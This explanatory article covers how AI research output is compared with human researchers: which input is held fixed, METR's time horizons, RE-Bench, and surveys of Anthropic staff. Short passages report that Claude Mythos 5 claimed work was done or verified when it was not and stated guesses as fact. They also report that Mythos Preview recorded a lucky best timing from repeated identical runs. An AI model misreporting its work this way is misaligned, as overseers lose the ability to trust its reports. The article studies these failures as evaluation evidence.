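# Which unit to hold fixed when comparing AI research output with that of human researchers

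## What is compared when an AI's research is set against a person's

Comparisons between AI systems and human researchers measure how much research each produces from a given amount of some input. The input can be one worker, an hour, a dollar, a unit of computation or a number of workers running at once, and which side does better often depends on the choice. An AI system may finish a project sooner than a person and for less money, yet use far more computing hardware and fail in most of its attempts. The question has drawn the most attention in AI research, where AI systems now write code and design and run experiments to develop their successors. Companies, evaluators and forecasters use such comparisons to estimate how much AI speeds up its own development, but they do not all hold the same input fixed.

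The AI in these comparisons is usually an agent, which is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Each running agent is called a copy, or instance. Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies at the same time, but a human researcher cannot be copied. This difference causes much of the difficulty in choosing a unit.

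### What counts as output

Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, defines research as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". This is the standard definition, taken from the Frascati Manual, the international handbook for research statistics. Nobody can measure that stock directly, so statistical offices mostly count what goes into research, and even that takes more than one unit. Eurostat publishes figures for spending and for research staff. It counts staff both by head and in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers are two people by head count but one full-time equivalent.

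An experiment that compares an agent with a person also needs a measure of results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two common measures and add their own. Most studies give the agent a fixed metric to improve, such as the time a program takes to train a small language model, and score the result with software. Others submit AI-written papers to blind peer review. Peer review is noisy. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Peer review also hides effort, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

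Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the research question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They did this for two papers, allowing six days of elapsed time, $3,000 of credit for the AI model and a separate allowance for experiments. The graders rejected both results, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents stopped with less than half of the model credit spent, so it would be wrong to divide their output by $3,000, which was the limit and not the amount used.

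Most quantitative comparisons with people use scores from software because these scores can be taken at any point in a project. But they cover only the part of research that someone has managed to reduce to a number in advance.

### What goes in

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. The labour may be human or artificial. When an AI does it, the labour also uses compute, so a full account has to separate two kinds of compute. Inference compute is what an AI uses to think and write, and people often count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Experiment compute is what is used to run experiments, whether a human or an AI designed them. It is usually counted in GPU-hours; a GPU is the type of chip used to train and run AI models.

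In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) base their model of AI progress on this split between human researchers, inference compute and experiment compute. There is little data on the split. They cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest, and another that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training a model. They found no data on inference compute as a share of research spending.

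Elapsed time and money are inputs of a different sort. Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is counted from a project's start to its end, however many workers it uses. It depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence, because each step uses what was learned in the one before, and how much can be done in parallel. Money is a common unit for adding up different inputs. To get one figure for the growth of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending.

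That leaves five candidates for what to hold fixed:

- the individual: one copy of the AI against one person;
- time: the same number of hours on the clock for both;
- money: the same budget, covering wages, tokens and experiments;
- computation: the same number of tokens or, more often, of GPU-hours for experiments;
- the workforce running at once: the same number of parallel workers, or the same total of worker-hours across all of them.

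A study that equalises one of these units normally leaves the others unequal. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore represents the budget of an AI research system as a vector, with separate entries for deliberation, experiments, debugging, review, human time and total cost, rather than as a count of agents.

Many published results do not give enough detail to fill in such a vector. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of well-known agent benchmarks whose papers disclosed inference cost "in essentially no form". An agent that makes ten times as many model calls as another may rank higher only because it spends more, and readers cannot tell unless the budget is reported. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that the same confusion will arise over people who work with AI, because two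 equally able researchers with unequal computing budgets will produce unequal bodies of work and others will attribute the difference to the researchers.

### Score curves

If software can score unfinished work, a study can record how the score changes over a whole project. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, starts its 2026 note on metrics of agent capability with two such curves, s_A(x) and s_H(x), which give the scores an agent and a human reach after an expenditure of x. The score might be the speed-up of a program or the share of a set of problems solved. Expenditure can be money, tokens or time, provided that both curves use the same unit or can be converted to one. It is also useful to define the inverses, x_A(s) and x_H(s), as the smallest expenditures at which the agent and the human reach a score of s.

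One way to compare an AI's research with a person's is by **score at equal input**, which means fixing a budget x and comparing s_A(x) with s_H(x). Most evaluations of AI models use this form, at least when comparing one model with another. Its weakness is that differences in score have no natural scale. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) point out in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, that a result twice as good generally has no definite meaning, because no one knows in advance how much harder it was to reach. Going from 40% to 80% may be easy on one task and take years on another.

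**Input at equal score.** At a fixed score s, the ratio x_H(s)/x_A(s) is how many times more input the human needs than the AI. Hansen and colleagues prefer this form because "seven times faster" means the same thing on any task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applies it to people working with AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 in human working time.

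This form gives no number to report if a worker never reaches the chosen score. One fix is to imagine restarting the attempt until it succeeds and to include the failed attempts in the total. For AI models, METR notes a version called cost of pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. At a 10% success rate, a $5 attempt has a cost of pass of $50.

The **crossing point** is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the human, that is, the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). When x is money, METR calls this the expenditure horizon. It exists only if the agent leads at some budget and the human overtakes it at a larger one.

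Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple reason why that should happen. Think of possible improvements as apples on a tree. The agent picks quickly, at rate r_A per dollar, but can reach only a share λ of the apples. The human picks at a slower rate r_H and can reach all of them. After spending x alone, each leaves this share unpicked:

agent: λe^(−r_A·x) + (1 − λ)

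human: e^(−r_H·x)

If λr_A is greater than r_H, the agent makes faster progress at the start. But its remainder never falls below 1 − λ, while the human's falls towards zero, so the human eventually overtakes it. The model is deliberately crude, as it assumes that finding one improvement does not help in finding the next and leaves out people who use AI. Its curves still have the same general shape as those METR regards as typical of most tasks today, with agents flattening out earlier than people.

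Two AI systems can also change rank as they are given more time, and this is easier to observe than a change between an AI and a person. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, an agent running OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes, and one running Anthropic's Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. It finished ahead on the benchmark's leaderboard, with 67.1% at an estimated $7.90 per task against Astra's 63.1% at $3.56. A ten-minute test would therefore have ranked Astra first, and a one-hour test Fable. However, the scores at earlier times come from one-hour runs that were cut off afterwards, and an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently. METR raises the same problem for people, who plan a day's work differently from a week's.

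The form of comparison can change a trend as well as a ranking. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and human experts design experiments for the same eight AI research problems. Frontier models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the compute multiplier, a ratio based on the experiment compute a model needs to match an expert's score. The same runs show a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration when measured by final score, ignoring compute.

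### When one number is enough

Headlines tend to report one ratio, such as "ten times cheaper". Whether one ratio can describe two whole curves depends on their shapes. Suppose that an agent gets from every dollar exactly what a human gets from k dollars, so that s_A(x) = s_H(kx) for every x. To reach any score s, the agent then needs x_H(s)/k, and so

x_H(s)/x_A(s) = k

whatever score one picks. On a graph with a logarithmic expenditure axis, the agent's curve is the human's curve moved sideways by log k. The implication runs the other way too: if the ratio is k at every score, the curves can differ only by this constant stretch.

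Two rising curves related in this way never cross after the start, unless k is 1 and they are the same curve, so a crossing rules out a constant ratio. If an agent leads early and a human leads late, the ratio is above 1 for easy scores, exactly 1 at the crossing and below 1 for harder scores, and it has no finite denominator at scores the agent never reaches. An agent can therefore be ten times cheaper than a human for a routine result but not for a difficult one on the same task. METR also sees reason to doubt that ratios between successive generations of models are constant, because new models seem to gain most at high expenditure, where they reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any price.

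METR catalogues ten metrics. Five describe agents without a human baseline, which is a measured human result used to judge an AI. These five are: the score at a fixed level of spending, the score where the curve flattens, the spending needed to reach a fixed score, the slope of the curve, and the score minus the value of what was spent. The other five use the human curve.

| Metric | In terms of the curves | Main limitation |
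|---|---|---|
| Binary time horizon | Whether s_A at a set budget reaches the score of a human after a known time | Discards how far the agent fell short or went beyond |
| Continuous time horizon | x_H(s_A(x)): what a human would need to match the agent's score at budget x | Needs the whole human curve |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest x with s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | No finite value if the agent always leads; unstable if the curves have similar slopes |
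| Expenditure saving | Largest value of x_H(s_A(x)) − x | Needs the human curve as far as the agent's scores extend |
| Relative cost | x_H(s)/x_A(s) | Varies with s unless the curves differ by a constant stretch |

Only the relative cost stays useful once agents beat people at every budget.

All ten depend on what x contains. METR recommends including every cost, experiments as well as tokens or wages. Optimisation researchers faced a similar choice long before AI agents. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) distinguish the computing time an algorithm uses from the number of candidate solutions it tries. They regard the number of trials as the better measure when each trial is expensive, as a physical experiment is, and computing time as more important when someone needs an answer by a deadline. They advise reporting both. For an AI agent, tokens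 correspond roughly to the algorithm's own computing time, and GPU-hours to the trials.

### One invented project, five verdicts

The following numbers are invented. They describe one research task on which a researcher and an AI both reach a score of 100.

The researcher works 40 hours over a calendar week of 168 hours and earns $6,000. The experiments use 20 GPU-hours at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Twenty copies of an AI agent work separately for 10 hours, and each copy uses $60 of tokens and 8 GPU-hours. The best copy scores 100 and the typical copy scores 60.

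| What is counted | Researcher | Twenty copies | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time to score 100 | 168 hours | 10 hours | About 17 times faster |
| Worker-hours to score 100 | 40 | 200 | 5 times worse |
| Money to score 100 | $6,050 | $1,600 | 3.8 times cheaper |
| Experiment compute to score 100 | 20 GPU-hours | 160 GPU-hours | 8 times worse |
| Score of one worker | 100 | 60 (typical copy) | Below the human |

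In calendar time, the twenty copies finish 16.8 times as fast as the researcher, taking 10 hours where the researcher takes a week, or 168 hours. The researcher works for 40 of those hours, four times as long as the copies take. The remaining factor of 4.2 (168/40) comes from the nights, the weekend and the other hours when the researcher is not working. In worker-hours, the copies use 200 (20 × 10), five times the researcher's 40.

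The researcher costs $6,000 in wages and $50 in GPU time, for a total of $6,050. The copies cost 20 × $60 = $1,200 in tokens and 160 × $2.50 = $400 in GPU time, for a total of $1,600. The researcher therefore costs about 3.8 times as much, but this ratio depends heavily on the low price of GPU time. If a GPU-hour cost p dollars, the totals would be 6,000 + 20p for the researcher and 1,200 + 160p for the copies, which are equal when p is about 34. Above that price, the same agents doing the same work would cost more than the researcher.

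The last row compares scores, whereas the other rows compare inputs. A copy had 10 hours to reach its score, and the researcher had 40. To compare them at equal hours, we would need the researcher's score after 10 hours, but the example gives only the score after 40.

Running several attempts and keeping the best (best-of-k, here with k = 20) is cheap if software can pick the winner, but it can be costly if a person has to read each copy's report. At the researcher's wage of $150 an hour, an hour and a half of reading per copy would use up the AI's saving of $4,450, or $222.50 per copy. The AI's calendar advantage would also shrink, because nobody can use the best result until someone has found it.

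### Three questions that need different units

None of the five verdicts is the true one with the others as distortions. They answer different questions.

Someone may want to know what an AI can do at all, for instance whether it could carry out a dangerous project or solve a problem that has defeated people. For this question, evaluators can give the AI a generous budget and report the score at which further spending stops helping. They still have to record the number of attempts, because in the invented project the AI can reach 100, but a user who runs one copy once should expect about 60. The test of AI agents by Kirgis and colleagues addressed a question of this kind, since the graders judged whether the agents' papers were good enough, not whether they were good value.

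Whether an AI is worth using depends on the cost of reaching the quality the user needs, including the cost of experiments and human checking. Cunningham and colleagues use this unit in their definition of "R&D automatability", which requires AI to make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". The twenty copies meet that standard on this one task as long as GPU-hours are cheap and checking is easy.

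It is harder to determine how much AI speeds up a whole field, because that depends on what the field is short of. Counting the AI's working hours is not enough. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading the 3.1 figure as a threefold speed-up, because it measures how long agents ran, not what they found. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classes agent use relative to labour costs as an input and research experiments as an output.

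The invented project shows how much the answers can differ. In a laboratory with idle GPUs, the agents finish in 10 hours what would otherwise have taken a week. In a laboratory whose GPUs are fully booked, the 160 GPU-hours they use would have supported eight projects by human researchers. If that laboratory gave all its work to agents, each project would finish sooner after it started, but the laboratory would produce only an eighth as many results per month.

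## One AI against one researcher

The most familiar comparison is between one AI and one person, and the public often hears its result as the claim that a model is "as good as a researcher". That claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies which researcher and how much running software counts as one AI.

### Which researcher

The researcher could be a typical member of the profession, a new hire, the best person in the field or a whole team, and an AI may beat one of these and fall far short of another. Anthropic used more than one standard in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The card includes automated research tasks with score thresholds that represent hours of skilled human work. On a task to speed up a program, a 200-fold speedup represents eight hours and a 300-fold speedup represents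 forty. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, and across the tasks it passed every four-hour and eight-hour threshold and two of the three forty-hour thresholds. Yet Anthropic concluded from daily use that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. These findings are compatible because the tasks are well-specified problems that take a person a week at most, while much of a researcher's job is less well specified or takes longer.

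If an evaluator compares an AI with the best human, the score the AI must beat depends on how many people take the test. Suppose the AI would outscore a share p of researchers. If the evaluator picks n researchers at random, the AI outscores all of them with probability pⁿ.

| The AI scores higher than | Beats 1 person | Beats the best of 5 | Beats the best of 20 | Beats the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
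| 90% of researchers | 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% of researchers | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% of researchers | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

An AI at the 95th percentile of researchers will usually beat the best of five people and almost never the best of a hundred. TasteVal uses the best expert attempt on each task as its baseline, which is harder to beat than the typical expert's attempt. But the best of a small group is rarely the best in the field, since a random group of 20 has only an 18% chance of including anyone from the top 1%.

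Repeated attempts by the AI shift the result the other way. Suppose the AI's and the people's attempts have the same distribution of scores, so neither side is better. If the AI makes k attempts and people make n, all independent, each attempt is equally likely to score highest, so the AI gets the top score with probability k/(n + k). With eight attempts against one person's single attempt, the AI has an 89% chance of "beating the human". With one attempt against eight people, it has an 11% chance.

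In a biology test of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and compared the results with those of human participants. Its chart shows each model's mean score, which does not rise just because there are more attempts. The chart omits individual runs that scored below the median human, but a separate panel gives the range of each model's scores.

### How to measure the human side

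Small groups are also a problem when the standard is the typical researcher. With three randomly chosen researchers, the true median lies outside the range of their scores a quarter of the time. With five, this happens about 6% of the time, but their scores may be so far apart that the range gives only a rough idea of where the median is.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers following it should state how many people took the human test, how those people were recruited and how the test differed from the AI's. They must justify their choice of human statistic unless it is the mean or the same measure they use for the model. They can therefore compare the average person with a model's best attempt without justifying that choice, so readers need to check both statistics. Developers with no human results must explain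 why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks that mostly ask models questions about images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for the people who took the test. Omitting the time limit would matter more in research, where a person may do far better with a week than with an afternoon.

Expertise is hard to specify because a specialist's title does not guarantee a better result. In a two-day exercise held by Anthropic, pairs of people worked with Mythos 5 on a plant pathology problem, and pairs with general biology doctorates did better overall than pairs of plant pathologists. The model may have supplied what the generalists lacked, which is one reason to state whether the people in a baseline were allowed to use AI.

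Pay and preparation also affect what a baseline measures. A researcher on a flat fee has a reason to stop early. A researcher new to the software spends the first hours learning it, while the AI's developer may have spent weeks adjusting its prompts and tools. A baseline from unprepared outsiders is closer to a new hire's performance on the first day than to an established employee's.

Sometimes nobody has measured people on the task. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model found four of the problem's five key insights, while the older Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner had no human results for this, so it used people's work on a simplified version to estimate how long an experienced research engineer would need.

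### What counts as one AI

"One AI" can mean a model, a copy, a run or a system. The model is the trained program, and it does no research until someone starts a copy of it. A run is a copy's work on one task from start to finish. A system may join many copies and give them tools and a shared memory.

Memory makes it harder to say whether a series of AI sessions counts as one worker or several. Anthropic's staff carry lessons from one session to the next with memory files, which are notes that Claude reads at the start of a session or writes during it. If this worked perfectly, a series of sessions would amount to one employee who learns on the job. But Anthropic lists among Mythos 5's recurring failures that it repeated mistakes even when a correction was already available, for instance in a memory file. In another part of the biology test, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from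 earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, and left out the human baseline because the participants' results were no longer comparable.

Mythos 5 can also start subagents, separate copies that do part of a task and report back. While investigating a failed software release, it repeated a subagent's claim that an alert was part of the problem, although the alert had gone off before the release. Two copies contributed to that mistake, but the user dealt with a single assistant.

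One workable rule is to count as one AI everything that runs without human help from when a task is assigned to when a single result is submitted. The evaluator would then report how many copies ran, how many resources they used and what was in memory at the start. The rule gives reasonable but incomplete answers in some awkward cases.

A copy that works round the clock is one AI under this rule, although its working week is 4.2 times as long as a researcher's. It counts as one worker when comparing how hard a problem each can solve, but it may get through as much routine work as about four workers of the same speed. The extra hours are useful only if the copy can direct itself for that long, and Anthropic's staff listed "self-managing week-long ambiguous tasks" among the weaknesses of Mythos Preview.

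A system that makes twenty attempts and submits one also counts as one AI if it makes the choice itself, since researchers discard drafts too. It has had outside help if a person picks the winner or if it can consult the final scoring software before it submits. Picking the best result can also reward luck. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That was 1.4% faster than the same program's stable median, recorded in the system's own notes as about 7.58 microseconds.

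A thousand copies of an AI that share blind spots can do a thousand separate tasks, but they may be little better than one copy at reviewing a flawed argument, because if one copy misses an error, the others will probably miss it too.

### Asking staff whether an AI could replace a colleague

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its employees about whether Mythos Preview could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with these respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for the previous model.

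Four out of 18 is 22%. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff with that view could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. The 22% is also the share of people who thought the AI had an even chance of doing the job, not the probability that it could.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research was an earlier version of this survey, with 16 respondents. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected most strongly to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw none.

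METR also thought the survey's wording could lead respondents to give answers that implied a lower risk. The title named the safety level at issue, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five respondents first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these exchanges, but it found that one of the five never directly answered the question and faulted Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but because of outside evidence, including its own tests.

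It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an option for very low probabilities and a record of how long each respondent had used the model. The Mythos Preview survey had only two more respondents, so the complaint about sample size still applies. METR's doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work also still applies. In a separate METR (2026) survey of AI use, METR's own staff reported the smallest gain of any subgroup in the value of their work. METR suspects that they were thinking of its past findings of a gap between perceived and actual productivity.

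Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a different remedy. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, would prefer a third party to question staff about AI's effect on their productivity. It cares more about respondents understanding the exact definitions than about an unbiased sample. For the replacement question, making sure respondents understand the definitions seems more urgent than reducing sampling bias. Anthropic said that some of the five people it contacted had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, and a larger sample with the same misunderstanding would not correct that error.

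Evidence now comes from actual use as well as surveys. Anthropic had Claude search a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for problems, including mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not. These counts show what kinds of failure occur, but comparing the model with a colleague would also require the error rate of employees on similar work.

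*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives later figures from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. But on Anthropic's general index of capability, Mythos 5 is slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, and Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. The post suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for Anthropic's internal work. If so, its score is better evidence of how well it does jobs at Anthropic than of how well it does research in general.

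METR has since had much closer access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing data and the performance of unreleased models. With this access, METR could check staff opinions against records, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

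### Whether the individual is the right unit

A laboratory deciding whether to fill a post needs to know if an AI could do the whole job, so the natural unit of comparison is the individual researcher. An average over tasks would hide the few duties that only a person can perform, and those duties may be the reason the post exists. The comparison should also cover more than the first few months, because employers take on junior researchers partly for the senior researchers they will become, whereas a model improves mainly when its developer replaces it with a new one.

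Comparing individuals also matters when a problem depends on the best idea any one mind can produce. If no copy of Mythos Preview could reach the fifth insight in the unpublished machine-learning problem, a million copies working separately would not reach it either. Total output would not show this limit.

The case against using the individual as the unit is that an AI is easy to copy. Employers count researchers because researchers are scarce and work roughly similar hours. Neither is true of AI copies. Another copy requires only the computation needed to run it, and a company can use the same amount of computation to run one copy or fifty. An AI that does half as much as a researcher may still be a bargain if two copies cost less than a salary. Counting individuals also doesn't measure what limits a laboratory that uses AI, which is money, chips and people's time for checking results.

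A laboratory may also speed up without replacing anyone. METR argues that AI progress could still accelerate greatly if, for example, AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people kept control of the overall direction. Anthropic considers a dramatic acceleration unlikely unless AI can replace many of its senior researchers, or has extreme specialised skills that staff would readily notice. The disagreement is partly about what holds research back. If good direction is scarce, an AI that cannot replace a senior researcher will barely change the pace. If carrying out the work is the slow part, progress could speed up greatly even if every employee truthfully said that the AI could not replace a colleague.

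## Holding time fixed

People use the word "time" for three quantities, which can differ by a factor of twenty on a single project, so giving an AI and a person the same number of hours may not make a comparison fair.

Besides elapsed time, a comparison can use labour time, the total hours worked by all workers, or task length, the working time a skilled person would need for the task, whoever does it. In the invented project above, the twenty copies took 10 hours of elapsed time and 200 hours of labour time, and the task length was 40 hours.

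Task length stays the same when a faster AI does the task, whereas elapsed time and labour time vary between runs and grow when a run goes badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of error. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and its other 96 actions changed nothing outside the conversation.

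### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an experiment from 2024, began the comparison of AI agents and human researchers over equal hours. It sets seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, called environments. One is to repair a language model with a damaged embedding, the part that turns text into numbers. Software scores the work, and the score can keep rising as the solution improves.

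Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. Wijk and colleagues then ran several public AI models of the day on the same problems, with varying time budgets and agent designs.

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
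| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Each expert's attempt lasted eight hours, so 32 hours of human time means four experts' attempts, of which only the best counts. The agents' time could also be divided into several attempts, but their length could vary. An agent could split 32 hours into four eight-hour attempts or sixty-four half-hour attempts. The experiment therefore equalised total labour time, not elapsed time. If all the attempts ran at once, the four experts would take eight hours, and the sixty-four half-hour agent attempts would take thirty minutes.

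Splitting the time affects the two sides differently. An agent that stops improving after an hour does better with eight fresh starts than with one eight-hour run, so a flexible choice of split hides some of this weakness. For people, going from 8 to 32 hours added attempts but no more time to learn. One researcher with four working days could have built on the first day's results, which four people each starting from nothing could not do. On the other hand, the best of four attempts may come from an unusually strong expert. Which effect is larger is unclear.

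The fourfold lead at two hours may also be a modest result, because the average human score at that point was probably low. The human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour score presumably comes from people who had planned for a full day and may still have been reading the code. Even after eight hours, nearly a fifth of the attempts ended at zero. The change in ranking as the time budget grows is more informative than either ratio.

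Models have since improved greatly on these tasks. On its *RE-Bench* page, Stanford AIMS Lab calculates from METR's run logs how often each model reached a set passing score. The pass rate was 1% for o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024), 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These rates do not show whether Opus 4.6 would beat the best of four experts at 32 hours, but later models have almost no room to improve on its pass rate.

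### How METR's time horizon works

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses time in another way. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR calculates it in five steps.

1. It assembles tasks that software can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version of the suite that METR used in early 2026 had 228, including five from RE-Bench.
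2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
3. It runs the AI on each task several times and records each run as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task length.
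5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve, as METR (2026) sets it out in an analysis of its own modelling choices, is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and would still pass a fifth of 48-hour tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the gap was wider, with roughly 12 hours at 50% and little more than one hour at 80%.

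The formula does not include the AI's working time. Each run has a limit on time and tokens, but METR tries to set the token limit high enough that more tokens would not raise the success rate, and does not try to match it to what the human had. An AI that took twice as long on every task would have the same horizon, as long as it stayed within the limits.

A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean the AI works for 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they need fewer actions and look up less information. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

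The limits can still affect the result. According to METR's note on metrics, the UK's AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. So two horizons are comparable only if both evaluators set the same limit or set limits high enough not to affect the result.

The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it averages over tasks that take people the same time but differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers.

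Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's time horizon therefore partly measures how much serial work an AI can sustain, which RE-Bench's 32-hour totals did not test.

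### The latest horizons and how uncertain they are

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

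In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's earlier update, had given nearly the same rate for models from 2024 and 2025 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

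Long horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks and the time humans need for them is uncertain. The earlier suite had no task over 30 hours. Once an AI passes nearly every task, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%. Adding longer tasks is expensive. If three people each take 40 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of expert work to estimate the length of that one task.

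METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the tasks recorded as longest probably have overestimated times, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

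Oddly, failures on very easy tasks can also raise the 50% horizon because of the formula used. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

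The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%.

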